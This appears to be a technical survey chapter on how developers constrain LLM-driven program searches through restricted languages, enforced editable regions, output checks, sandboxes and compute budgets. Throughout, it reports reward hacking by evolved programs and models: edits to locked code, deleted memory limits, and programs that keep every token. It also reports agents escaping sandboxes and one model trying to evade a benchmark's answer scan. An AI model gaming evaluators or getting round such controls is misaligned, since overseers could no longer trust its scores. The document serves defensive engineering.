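*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) points out that a language model writing ordinary code already limits the search to plausible programs. But the model can still write an implausible one, so this limit doesn't guarantee that any given program is excluded.

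Grammar-constrained decoding makes the grammar a hard limit on what a model can write. The model writes one token at a time, and before each choice a parser removes every token that could only lead outside the grammar. With the formula grammar above, the model could continue "sign(" with x or g, but not with a closing bracket or the name of a file. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that this can limit a program to a chosen set of function names. Commercial providers already offer versions of the technique, according to *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025).

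The developer needs a grammar first, and many small languages don't come with one. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that learns a grammar from documentation and from running programs. If the language itself can't express anything dangerous, a grammar that is too loose only lets through programs that fail to run, but it may let through a forbidden operation if it is the only thing separating the model from the rest of Python.

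Other systems give the language model less to write. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) extract modules from existing code and arrange them in a tree. An algorithm selects the broad changes to the tree, and the model fills in the remaining choices. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the model first designs whole networks. The system then divides one of them into slots with several options each. A conventional search tries the combinations within these fixed limits, which the model helped to set.

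Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of a restricted language in *Vulcan*. They first let Claude Opus 4.5 use ordinary code to write rules for managing computer systems, such as which item to delete from a full cache. Several of the rules, including the best one, declared 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item but used up to 40. This let the cache hold more than it should have, which raised the score. In a second experiment, a coding agent wrote ten rules. Four changed counters that they were only supposed to read, and one could free the same memory twice, a bug that the tests never triggered.

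The researchers then created a language called Anvil, which has numbers, arithmetic, conditions and bounded loops, but no pointers, arrays, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The compiler rejects any program outside the language's grammar. Every program it accepts eventually stops and has no memory errors or leaks, and nobody has to read the program to know this.

Anvil programs can't store data between decisions, although many good rules depend on history. Vulcan therefore supplies "listeners", ready-made components that keep averages, recent values and other statistics the program can read. Listeners are written in C++, outside Anvil, so the guarantees hold only if the listeners are safe too. Developers have to check each listener once, instead of checking every candidate program.

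One task was to finish jobs by a deadline using spot machines, which are cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. With the same search budget, Anvil programs saved 1.7 times as much money as programs from an unrestricted search. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that the restricted search did well here because it had less to explore. Programs with listeners also saved about 2.6 times as much as programs without them. On a harder version of the task with several regions, Anvil programs saved about 7% less than those from the unrestricted search.

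### What a valid program can still do

For the spot-machine task, an Anvil program returns one of three choices: use a spot machine, use a regular one, or wait. A program that always returns "wait" satisfies every guarantee but never finishes a job, so only the evaluator can reject it.

A language can remove some ways of cheating the evaluator. Anvil programs can't misreport the cache's bookkeeping, because the developers' code handles it. But a program can also score well by relying on something specific to the test. When Co-Reyes and colleagues trained agents only to balance a pole on a cart, the search found DQN's loss without the discount γ. With a second environment, it found the standard loss. Both versions obey the type rules, which don't specify where the loss will be used.

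Whether a valid program is safe to use also depends on the conditions it runs in. The best spot-machine program treats machines as scarce when they have been available less than 35% of the time. That threshold did well on recorded data, but the program could become expensive if the provider changes how it allocates machines.

A language also loses its guarantees if it lets programs bypass its rules. Rust, for example, checks memory use strictly but lets code marked "unsafe" bypass some of the checks. *Heimdall* (2026) uses language models to translate Linux kernel programs from C into Rust. Every model tested produced programs that passed both the compiler and the kernel's own verifier while bypassing the safer typed interface. The researchers added a tool that searches for such code and rejects it. Anvil needs no such tool because it has no unsafe operations of its own.

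## What keeps a language model from editing code it should leave alone?

Most code-evolution systems use Python instead of a smaller language such as Anvil, so developers usually restrict the model's edits to a fixed region of the file. They also usually fix the function signature (the function's name, inputs and type of output), which determines how the rest of the program uses the model's code. A fixed evaluator outside the search's control usually scores the result.

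A file for such a search might look like this:

```
MEMORY_LIMIT = 80                  # fixed

# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def place(models, gpus):           # the search may rewrite this
    ...
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def run(models, gpus):             # fixed
    return place(models, gpus)
```

Python ignores the two marker lines because they are comments. Any protection has to come from the software that applies the model's edits or runs the program.

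Models submit changes either as small edits, which replace a quoted passage of the program, or as full rewrites, in which the model returns the whole file. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses small edits like AlphaEvolve's.

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* calls the code around the editable region "immutable boilerplate", which the service leaves out of the model's prompt by default. A model that isn't given the fixed code is unlikely to quote from it, but it also has less information about how the program will use its function.

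Developers can even let a language model place the markers. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), a model put them around the steps that divide a map into regions and left the code for loading data and computing the metrics outside. That was a sensible choice, but the metrics code was still in the same file as the code that the search could change.

### A pure function in a fixed simulator

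*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) gives a clear example of a narrow editable region. The problem comes from geometry, where some curves and surfaces have singular points, such as a place where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove these points through a series of changes called blow-ups. To prove that the series ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Nobody had found a general ranking function for four or more dimensions in the number systems that Bérczi studied.

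AlphaEvolve could change only the ranking function, which takes a fixed list of measurements and returns a rank. The researcher fixed everything else. A simulator contained the test singularities, chose where to apply each blow-up, and computed the measurements, which were drawn from 26 that he had selected. The rank could stay level or rise for a while, but it had to fall within a limited number of steps.

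The first few runs still produced programs that cheated, because the simulator's state contained signals that change with time. One was the number of geometric pieces that the blow-ups had created so far. A program could return the negative of this number, which falls whenever a blow-up adds a piece, whatever happens to the singularity.

Bérczi restricted the inputs to a fixed set of measurements of the current state and added a test that identical inputs give identical outputs. This test can catch a function that uses random numbers or stores data from earlier calls. It can't catch one that takes the time as an input, because that function still gives the same output when all its inputs, including the time, are the same. The developer has to keep the time out of the inputs.

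After further changes to the tests and measurements, the search found a ranking function with no violations on 71 singularities. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. He extended the test set to 100 difficult cases, and the search found another function with no violations. Restricting edits to a narrow region made cheating harder, but he still had to revise the fixed parts by hand over about eleven experiments.

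### Small edits and full rewrites

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source frameworks on ten computer systems problems, such as scheduling and network routing. They found that full rewrites led to more frequent and subtler reward hacking than small edits. They describe two cases but give no rates, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was.

In the first case, the program had to assign language models to graphics processors (GPUs) with limited memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Python raises an error when a program uses a variable that doesn't exist, but the rewritten program caught the error and continued, so it could ignore the limit.

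The second program had to plan the cheapest way to copy data from one cloud region to several others. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds the paths. Full rewrites let the program skip some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%. An evolved program that copied all the data saved 31% compared with sending a separate copy to each destination.

Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs. Before switching, developers should remove any code the search doesn't need, so a rewrite has less to damage.

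They compare a limit on changed lines to a penalty used in reinforcement learning. There, training can maximize:

expected reward − β × D(new policy, old policy)

A limit on changed lines keeps each program close to its parent. It serves a similar purpose to a penalty on changes to a policy, which gives the probability of each action. In that penalty, D measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the penalty's strength.

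This comparison is a limited safety control because a hundred small edits in a row can produce a very different program. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour changes, since deleting one line can remove a memory limit.

Small edits also don't help if the editable region includes something the search should leave alone. In another task from Cheng and colleagues, a program coordinated several language-model agents that wrote software together. The evaluator deducted points for failures, including failures to verify the work. When the researchers let the search change the number and types of agents, it removed the agent that verified the work. The success rate on a separate programming test fell from 40% for the starting program to 30%, while the best version from a narrower search reached 53%.

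### A marked region and an enforced one

Cheng and colleagues argue that small edits would have protected the memory limit, because developers can put the limit outside the editable region. This is true only if the software rejects small edits outside that region. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that their software did not reject them.

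The CacheCraft system searches for ways to save memory when a language model processes a long prompt. The model stores intermediate results for every token, and an eviction policy determines which tokens' results to discard. Each candidate program has one function that scores the tokens and another that returns the positions of those to keep. The evaluator measures how accurately the model then answers questions about the prompt.

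Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full test while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens. With nothing discarded, the score was 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, looked at which tokens the policies kept, and found that they kept all of them. The search had removed five characters from the end of a line:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # keeps the best k tokens
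return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # keeps every token
```

The first part of the line rearranges the positions so that the best k come last, and `[-k:]` selects those k. If four tokens score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 and k is 2, the original line returns the positions of the second and fourth tokens, while the changed line returns all four. The evaluator measured accuracy but didn't count the tokens. After the researchers restored the missing characters, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 70.6 scored by the best existing method in their tests.

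For later runs, they narrowed the editable region to the scoring formula and left the selection function outside the markers. At iteration 1,073 of a 1,500-iteration run, the best program scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the tokens, close to the 91.2 of the best policy in the study. At iteration 1,264, a new program scored 95.6, about the same as with no tokens discarded. The model had edited the selection function, which was supposed to be locked, and removed the same five characters. The search didn't keep the legitimate program from iteration 1,073.

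CacheCraft used version 0.5.1 of OpenEvolve, an open-source framework modelled on AlphaEvolve. Developers used markers to show which part of the program they intended to be editable, but the framework didn't enforce this limit. Its default prompt asked for improvements to the program without mentioning the markers, and its code for applying small edits didn't check whether a change fell inside the editable region.

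This was the only one of three long runs to finish, which is not enough to tell how often such edits happen. Early in the same run, another edit outside the markers cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues expect any long search to change locked code eventually if nothing prevents it. Cheng and colleagues also used OpenEvolve, but they stopped their runs after 100 iterations, which gave the problem less time to appear. If their version had the same gap, using small edits would not have prevented the model from changing the fixed code.

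Full rewrites, on the other hand, can be compatible with a protected region. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a framework that lets the model rewrite the whole program while software makes sure that the fixed parts stay the same. Edit size and enforcement are therefore separate choices:

| | Region only marked | Region enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | CacheCraft's search changed the locked selection function | The software rejects edits outside the region |
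| Full rewrites | A rewrite deleted the memory limit in Cheng and colleagues' task | ShinkaEvolve keeps the fixed parts unchanged |

Cheng and colleagues' advice to start with small edits is still reasonable, but developers should first check that their framework enforces the region. For small edits, enforcement takes only a few steps:

1. Find the quoted passage in the parent program.
2. Check that the whole passage lies between the markers.
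3. Reject the edit if any part lies outside.
4. Otherwise, make the replacement.

Poudel and colleagues estimate that such a check would take about ten lines of code. They also recommend stating the rule in the prompt. This should reduce wasted edits, but the model may still ignore the rule, so the software has to check as well. For full rewrites, the software can copy only the text between the markers into the developer's original file, which discards any other changes the model made.

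Even an enforced region protects only the text of the program. While the program runs, code inside the region can change values outside it. In the example at the start of this section, the function `place` could contain these lines:

```
global MEMORY_LIMIT
MEMORY_LIMIT = 1000000
```

The fixed line at the top of the file would still read 80, and comparing the file with the original would show no change outside the region. But once `place` had run, any code that looked up the limit would get a million.

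### Checking the output before scoring it

An output check examines what the program produced, so it works no matter which line the model changed. CacheCraft now applies one to each policy that selects individual tokens:

1. Run the policy and collect the positions it returns.
2. Check that the number of positions equals the number of tokens it may keep.
3. Check that no position appears twice and that each one exists in the prompt.
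4. Measure accuracy only if every check passes.

A program that fails counts as invalid instead of receiving a low score. Cheng and colleagues prefer penalties for invalid programs, but as Google warns, the gain from cheating can outweigh a penalty. Even after a 20-point penalty, the first CacheCraft policy would have scored 75.6 when it kept every token, compared with 68.2 when it obeyed the limit.

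The check also has to come before the search chooses its next parents. Otherwise an exploit can spread, as it did from the program that scheduled only three transactions. The framework in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to inspect programs before they can become parents.

Output checks can also stop cheating in code that the search is allowed to write. In another task from Cheng and colleagues, the program had to spread the parts of a large model, called experts, evenly across GPUs. One candidate balanced them well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Locking the surrounding code would not have helped, because dividing the experts was the program's job. The researchers added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

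For the data-copying task, a check could confirm that all the data reaches every destination. For the memory task, the evaluator could add up the memory needed on each GPU and compare it with its own copy of the limit. Neither check relies on what the program reports about its own run.

A developer has to think of a requirement before writing a check for it, and some requirements are hard to test. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search modified the software around a language model that repairs security flaws, raising its score on 30 tasks from 46.7 to a perfect score. But when the researchers inspected the repairs, they found that the code was not secure. One evolved version of the software assumed that every task involved the same kind of memory error. Its repairs could pass the tests without fixing the general problem.

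### Setting parameters at run time

Another approach lets the model edit everything but replaces the important values when the program runs. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used it in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training had to reach a loss of 3.28, where the loss measures how badly the small model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on. An unrestricted program could win by redefining the loss as zero.

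Jin and colleagues' evaluator overrides these parts of each submitted program:

- the training data and the test data
- the length of the text sequences used in the test
- the function that computes the loss

The evaluator also prevents changes to the masks, which stop the model from seeing the tokens it has to predict or other documents. The submitted file may contain a different loss function, but the evaluator uses its own.

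The search still had enough freedom to be useful. After about 900 programs, the best one finished training in 172.7 seconds, compared with the record at the time of 175.2 seconds. Its main improvement was to store some large tables of weights at lower precision, in code that the evaluator did not replace.

Keeping the loss function fixed prevents the search from discovering a better one. Jin and colleagues accept this because they need to rule out trivial loss functions. They suggest that a future system could instead check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the original. This would allow a faster way of computing the same loss but would still exclude a different loss that trains models better.

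The same method would have helped with the memory limit. If the evaluator had set the limit at the start of each run, deleting the line from the file would have had no effect. The program could still have changed the value later, as `place` does above, or ignored it. To deal with both, the evaluator has to keep its own copy of the limit and check the result against it.

### Keeping the evaluator in a separate file

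That copy is easier to protect if the candidate program and the evaluator are in separate files and the search can write only to the candidate's file. In the map-dividing system described earlier, the evaluator loads the candidate from its file and calls a single function, `run_algorithm`, with a limit of 100 seconds. Even a full rewrite of the candidate's file therefore can't delete the code that calls this function or reports the score.

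*Harmony Harness* points out that any program able to write to the files that score it can edit its own grader, even if the grader is in a separate file. This is a particular risk when a language-model agent has general access to a computer. The paper's comparison systems had no built-in rule against such edits. The search could remove a rule inside the evolving code, so the protection has to come from outside, for example from file permissions that the search can't change.

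*Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve the software around other models, uses stricter controls. The model making the improvements can read results from practice tests but can write only to the software it is improving and its own working folder. Each test run receives a read-only copy of the software, a new workspace, and a version of the task without the answers or scoring information. The final test starts only after the software is frozen, and its results never go back to the search.

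Even with two protected files, the programs can affect each other while they run. When a Python evaluator loads a candidate directly, both share the same memory, so the candidate can replace the evaluator's scoring function in memory without editing either file. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid a similar problem when training a model to write code. The trainers tested the model's submitted code changes in a separate environment, so anything else the model had altered in its own environment could not directly affect the score.

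## What does an execution sandbox prevent?

A developer can stop a candidate from changing the evaluator's memory by running the two as separate processes, because the operating system gives each process its own memory. By default, the candidate can still read files, start other programs and use the network. A sandbox limits these actions while the candidate runs.

### A computer inside a computer

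In 1991, the ecologist Thomas Ray described an early sandbox for evolving programs. In his system, Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. On a real machine they would have resembled computer viruses, so Ray designed a virtual computer with its own set of 32 instructions and wrote software to simulate it. A real processor could not run these instructions directly, so the real machine handled the evolving programs only as data, like the text in a word processor.

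Ray started Tierra with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Random changes then produced many variants, including parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Programs could write only to their own memory but could read and run code anywhere, so the parasites broke no rule. If Ray had blocked access to other programs' code, he would have prevented both the parasites and the resistant hosts that evolved in response.

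The arithmetic interpreter in AutoML-Zero provides the same kind of isolation, but candidates can't use existing libraries and usually run more slowly than compiled code.

### From process limits to virtual machines

Candidates in Python usually need libraries and files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to files, memory and the network, and programs request access through system calls. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) arranges several isolation methods by how much of the kernel's work they move from the host (the real machine) into the isolated environment.

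A developer can run each candidate program as an ordinary process under an account with few file permissions, and limit its memory and running time. On Linux, a system-call filter can also reject chosen calls, such as the one that opens a network connection. These restrictions have little effect on speed, but the filter has to suit the program. According to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, a filter that works for most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed. Tailoring the filter is harder in a search, because the next candidate may import a different library and need different calls.

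A container gives a process its own files, process list and network settings. Developers can include the required libraries, so every candidate runs under the same conditions. Containers start quickly because they share the host's kernel. But they also give code direct access to some of the kernel's functions, as Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains, so a bug in one of those functions could expose the host.

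gVisor puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. If a candidate asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. The Sentry does need some help from the host, but it can make only a limited set of system calls and never passes on the candidate's own. A program can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

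Pure calculation runs at full speed in gVisor, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, but programs that make many system calls slow down. At the financial technology company Ant, intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call (gVisor, 2021). Newer versions may differ, but a gap like this can distort a search that scores programs by speed. Suppose program A calculates for 1.00 second and makes 100,000 system calls, while program B calculates for 1.05 seconds and makes none. At Ant's rates, A takes about 1.01 seconds outside gVisor and 1.08 seconds inside it. A search that timed both programs inside gVisor would choose B, although A is faster outside it.

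A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the boundary. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but says they use a lot of resources because each one reserves memory and starts a full copy of Linux.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reduced this overhead with Firecracker, a system for running small virtual machines. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* describes the first version, from 2018. It simulated only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for shutting the machine down. A machine started in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. At that speed, giving each of 10,000 candidates a new machine would add at most 21 minutes, even if the machines started one after another. The first version didn't support graphics processors, so it couldn't run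 candidates that need them to train neural networks.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and other software can run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, and the software that runs it stops it from accessing memory outside that block. The program can't make system calls and can call only the outside functions the developer supplies, so a program without a file function can't open a file. It also runs faster than most interpreted code, because the software translates it into machine instructions. But every candidate has to be available in this format, so for Python the developer needs a WebAssembly version of the interpreter, and some libraries may not work with it.

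The following table shows what happens in each case if a candidate tries to open a file of test answers on the host.

| Isolation | What happens to the request | Main drawback for a search |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic interpreter | The candidate has no instruction for making it | No existing libraries |
| Process limits and a filter | The host's kernel applies the file permissions and the filter | Different candidates may need different filters |
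| Container | The host's kernel looks only among the container's files | A kernel bug could expose the host |
| gVisor | The Sentry looks only among the files the developer made available | Slower file and network access |
| Firecracker | A separate kernel looks on the virtual disk | Start-up time, and no graphics processors in the 2018 version |
| WebAssembly | The candidate can make it only if the developer supplies a file function | Candidates and libraries need WebAssembly versions |

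A sandbox doesn't necessarily block network access, so developers also have to restrict it. gVisor's *Security Model* lists network connections among the things a program in gVisor can normally do. It recommends setting network rules on the container, because the sandboxed program can't change them there. Most candidates need no network access if the evaluator supplies their data.

If a candidate does need the network, a rule can limit it to approved addresses. But the rule restricts only where data comes from or goes, and an approved website might contain the test answers. A program might also misuse a service it is allowed to contact, without leaving the sandbox. This is one reason for the warning in gVisor's *Security Model* that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

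### Protecting the answers and the scores

A sandbox can protect the host and still leave the answers exposed. For example, gVisor's `runsc do` command, meant for quick trials, by default lets a program read every file on the host but not change any. A candidate run this way could copy the answers from an answer file, even though it couldn't damage the file. For serious testing, gVisor's developers recommend using it with a container system such as Docker, where the program can see only the files that the user chooses to include.

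It is safer to keep the evaluator outside the candidate's sandbox and pass only data between them. For a sorting program, one test would go like this:

1. The evaluator sends the list 7, 3, 9 into the sandbox.
2. The candidate returns 3, 7, 9.
3. The evaluator compares this with the correct answer, which never enters the sandbox, and measures the time with its own clock.
4. The evaluator writes the score to the database.

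A search can still learn something about the answers from the score. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports how many answers were right. The search could change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and know all 20 answers after 21 tests, without any program opening the answer file. To find out whether a program has learned anything more general, the developer needs a final test whose scores never go back to the search.

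Candidates also need isolation from one another. If two of them share a folder for temporary files, the second might load results that the first saved there and seem faster than it is, even though neither was written to cheat. A new workspace for each run prevents this. Candidates that run at the same time can also slow each other down, so the developer has to give each one a fixed share of the processor and memory. gVisor relies on the host for these limits.

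The framework in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* gives each language-model agent a Git worktree, a separate working folder with its own copy of the code. Four agents could work at once without overwriting each other's files, and the search finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as with a single agent. A worktree doesn't stop a program from opening files elsewhere on the machine, although the paper calls this setup "complete filesystem isolation". Each folder also includes the evaluation code, so developers who use this design should calculate the official score with a protected copy of that code.

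Capable agents are harder to isolate than ordinary candidate programs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

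The score database also needs protection, because the search uses it to choose parents. A candidate that could write to the database could give itself a high score without solving anything, so only the evaluator should have write permission.

Read access is less dangerous, but it may not help much. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, agents with access to the database could look up earlier programs and their scores. This brought no clear improvement, so the developers would have lost little by withholding it. With the stronger of the two models tested, a separate checking agent flagged 16.6% of programs as cheating when the agents had access and 7.8% when they didn't. Each figure averages only two runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

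### How Evo-Bench divides access

*Evo-Bench* combines most of these protections. In this benchmark, one language model (the "improver" here) rewrites the software that a second model uses for tasks such as web research and office work. The second model stays the same, so any gain has to come from the software. The improver has its own sandbox, and each test run takes place in another.

| Item | Improver's access | Access during a test run |
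|---|---|---|
| Software under improvement | Can read and change it | Has a read-only copy |
| Working folder | Can read and change its own | Has a new one each time |
| Practice answers, scores and records of earlier runs | Can read them | None |
| Scoring code | Cannot change it | None |
| Final test | None | Receives the tasks without answers, after the software is frozen |

The host keeps the scoring code, the test set definitions and the count of evaluations. The improver can request up to 20 practice evaluations, and it can't get more by changing a counter in its own sandbox.

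The improver can read the answers to the 160 practice tasks because it needs to find out why earlier attempts failed. Separate sandboxes can't stop it from writing those answers into the software, which then goes into the sandbox for the test run. The researchers scan the software and the records of each run for this kind of leak. The final test also uses 448 different tasks, so memorised practice answers would be of little use there.

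The researchers left web access on because many of the tasks require it. Software scans the returned pages for known signs of benchmark answers, and a run scores zero if such material reaches the model. An unsuccessful search for answers carries no penalty. The scan can miss reworded or encoded answers, so the researchers also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex examine the full record of every run. The audit showed that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scan, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero.

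Controls on web content are weaker than those on files. A test run can't read the practice answers, whatever form they take, because they aren't in its sandbox. The scan or audit can catch an answer on the web only by recognising it.

The search still produced large improvements under these restrictions. The best model raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by human-designed software. The experiment had no unrestricted version, so the results don't show how much the restrictions limited the improvement.

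### What leaves the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a program can do during a test. Afterwards, the program's score goes into the database, its text may go into the prompt for later candidates, and the winning program goes into use.

The score can be wrong even if the isolation is perfect. The CacheCraft policy that kept every token needed no access to the host or to the answers, so a stronger sandbox can't catch such a policy, though an output check can.

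A program's text can cause problems even if the program never runs. In code evolution, a language model reads earlier programs along with their comments. If a comment falsely says that a memory limit no longer applies, the model may write its next program as if that were true, and a human reviewer may also believe it. Developers can remove comments before the model or a reviewer reads the program, but they then lose explanations that might have helped.

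The winning program may do harm using only the access it needs for its job. Suppose a search develops a rule for deleting old backups, and the evaluator rewards it for freeing space without deleting anything that users later ask for. If nobody in the test data asks for a backup more than a year old, a rule that deletes all backups that old will score very well. It stays within the sandbox's restrictions, and the deleted files are only copies made for the test. In real use, the same rule could delete the only copy of a company's tax records.

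A program may also behave differently outside the test. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, found this in Avida, a later system similar to Tierra. He wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same.

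Ofria then supplied random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs evolved to use their faster behaviour only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Developers can likewise monitor a discovered program after release and keep some of the sandbox's limits in place. For example, a fixed program could review the backup rule's proposed deletions and always keep at least one copy of each file. But the developer has to think of that requirement first, and the rule is useful only if it can delete some real files.

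## What do time and compute budgets control?

A program that stays inside its sandbox can still run for a week or fill the disk. Developers therefore limit the time, memory or training steps each candidate can use. They also limit the whole search by the number of programs, the number of tokens or the money spent.

If every candidate gets the same amount of time, then:

total evaluation time = number of candidates × time per candidate

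With 20 hours on one graphics processor, a developer can train 60 candidates for 20 minutes each, or 12 candidates for 100 minutes each. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried several such divisions in a search for the smallest language model that met a loose quality requirement. The 60 short runs found the smallest model. Longer runs found models that predicted text better but had more parameters.

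### How a time limit affects what wins

AlphaEvolve evolves search procedures for mathematical problems, and each procedure has a fixed time to run, such as 100 seconds in an example from Georgiev and colleagues. Suppose procedure A finds a good construction within 30 seconds and nothing better after that. Procedure B would find a much better construction, but only after spending three minutes building a table. After 100 seconds B has produced nothing, so the search drops it. The time limit leaves slow algorithms like B in the search space but keeps the search from selecting them.

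Work can continue beyond the time limit for a single procedure, because each procedure starts from the best construction that earlier ones found. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the final result often comes from a chain of specialised procedures, with early ones exploring broadly and later ones making small refinements. An hour's work can succeed if it splits into 100-second steps that each improve the construction. B still fails, because half a table doesn't improve the construction.

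*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) lets an AI agent edit one file of language-model training code overnight. Each version trains a small model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. The agent keeps a change if the model predicts unseen text better. The design spread quickly, and one industry analyst named the combination of one editable file, one metric and one time limit "the Karpathy Loop" (Fortune, 2026).

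The fixed time limit makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes. A larger model completes fewer training steps in five minutes, so it does better only if each step helps enough to make up for that. If the limit were 1,000 steps instead, a larger model could take as long as it needed. The search also finds the best model for the machine it runs on, which Karpathy counts as an advantage, but he notes that people with different machines can't compare their results. A faster processor completes more steps in five minutes, so a different model may do best on it.

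Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, show how much the best settings found in a search can depend on the time limit. They searched, partly by hand, for good settings for networks that predict physical simulations. On a task about sound waves in a maze, a fairly small network with a high learning rate won under a 12-hour limit. When they repeated the search with a 36-hour limit, a larger network with a lower learning rate won, and its error was 4.7 times lower. Both networks were still improving when time ran out, so a longer limit might have produced a different winner again.

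A program can also adapt to the time limit. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six programs that had done well with 10 minutes of training and trained them for an hour. After 30 minutes, each had reached its current quality with 28 to 43% less time, data or training updates than the original program needed. By 60 minutes, all six were behind the original. Part of the reason was the learning rate, or step size, which in one program fell to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning.

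The ideas in such programs could still be useful. When the researchers ran a new search with an hour of training per candidate and let it draw on the earlier discoveries, its best program beat the original at 60 minutes.

### Cheap tests first

Developers can avoid choosing between many short tests and a few long ones by testing in stages, as in AlphaEvolve's cascade. The later tests are usually longer and closer to the real task.

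Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, a quick test takes a minute and the full test takes an hour. Running the full test on all of them takes 1,000 hours. If 5% pass the quick test and only those get the full test, the total is about 67 hours. But a program that does well only at full scale fails the quick test, so the developer never learns how good it was.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe the search that produced the optimizer Lion. They wanted an optimizer for training runs that take days on 512 of Google's TPU chips, but they couldn't test thousands of candidates at that scale. Instead, they tested candidates on proxy tasks small enough for a single older chip to finish within 20 minutes. The real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger.

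Scores on the proxy tasks kept rising throughout the search, but results on a task about 500 times larger improved at first and then got worse. The decline began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another. From then on, the search was finding programs that suited the proxy tasks at the expense of the larger one.

Half of the 50 runs began to decline early. Runs that declined later tended to produce programs that did better on the larger task, so a developer who stopped every run early would have lost some of the best programs.

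In the search that led to the Lion optimizer, the team selected promising programs by their proxy scores and tested them on a task 10 times as large as the proxy. Only programs that beat the existing baseline went on to a task 100 times as large. This removed many programs that didn't generalise, and the team later simplified one of the remaining programs into Lion. Even the largest of these tasks was far smaller than the real ones, so the team still had to test Lion at full size. It beat the standard optimizers on many image tasks, but on some large language datasets the difference was not statistically significant.

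### Why more candidates mean more lucky scores

Suppose all the programs in a search are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus a random error. The program with the best score is then the one with the largest error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected value of the largest of n errors is at most √(2 ln n).

To see why, call the errors X₁ to Xₙ and the largest one M. For any positive number λ:

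exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ E[exp(λX₁)] + … + E[exp(λXₙ)] = n exp(λ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because one positive term can't exceed the sum of them all. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λ/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

This limit is about 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. The actual averages are about 2.5 and 3.9. If an accuracy test has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 100 equally good programs will look about 7.5 points better than it is.

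Averaging m independent tests of each program divides the standard deviation by √m. Testing every program twice therefore brings the limit for 10,000 candidates back down to 3.0, but it doubles the compute needed for evaluation.

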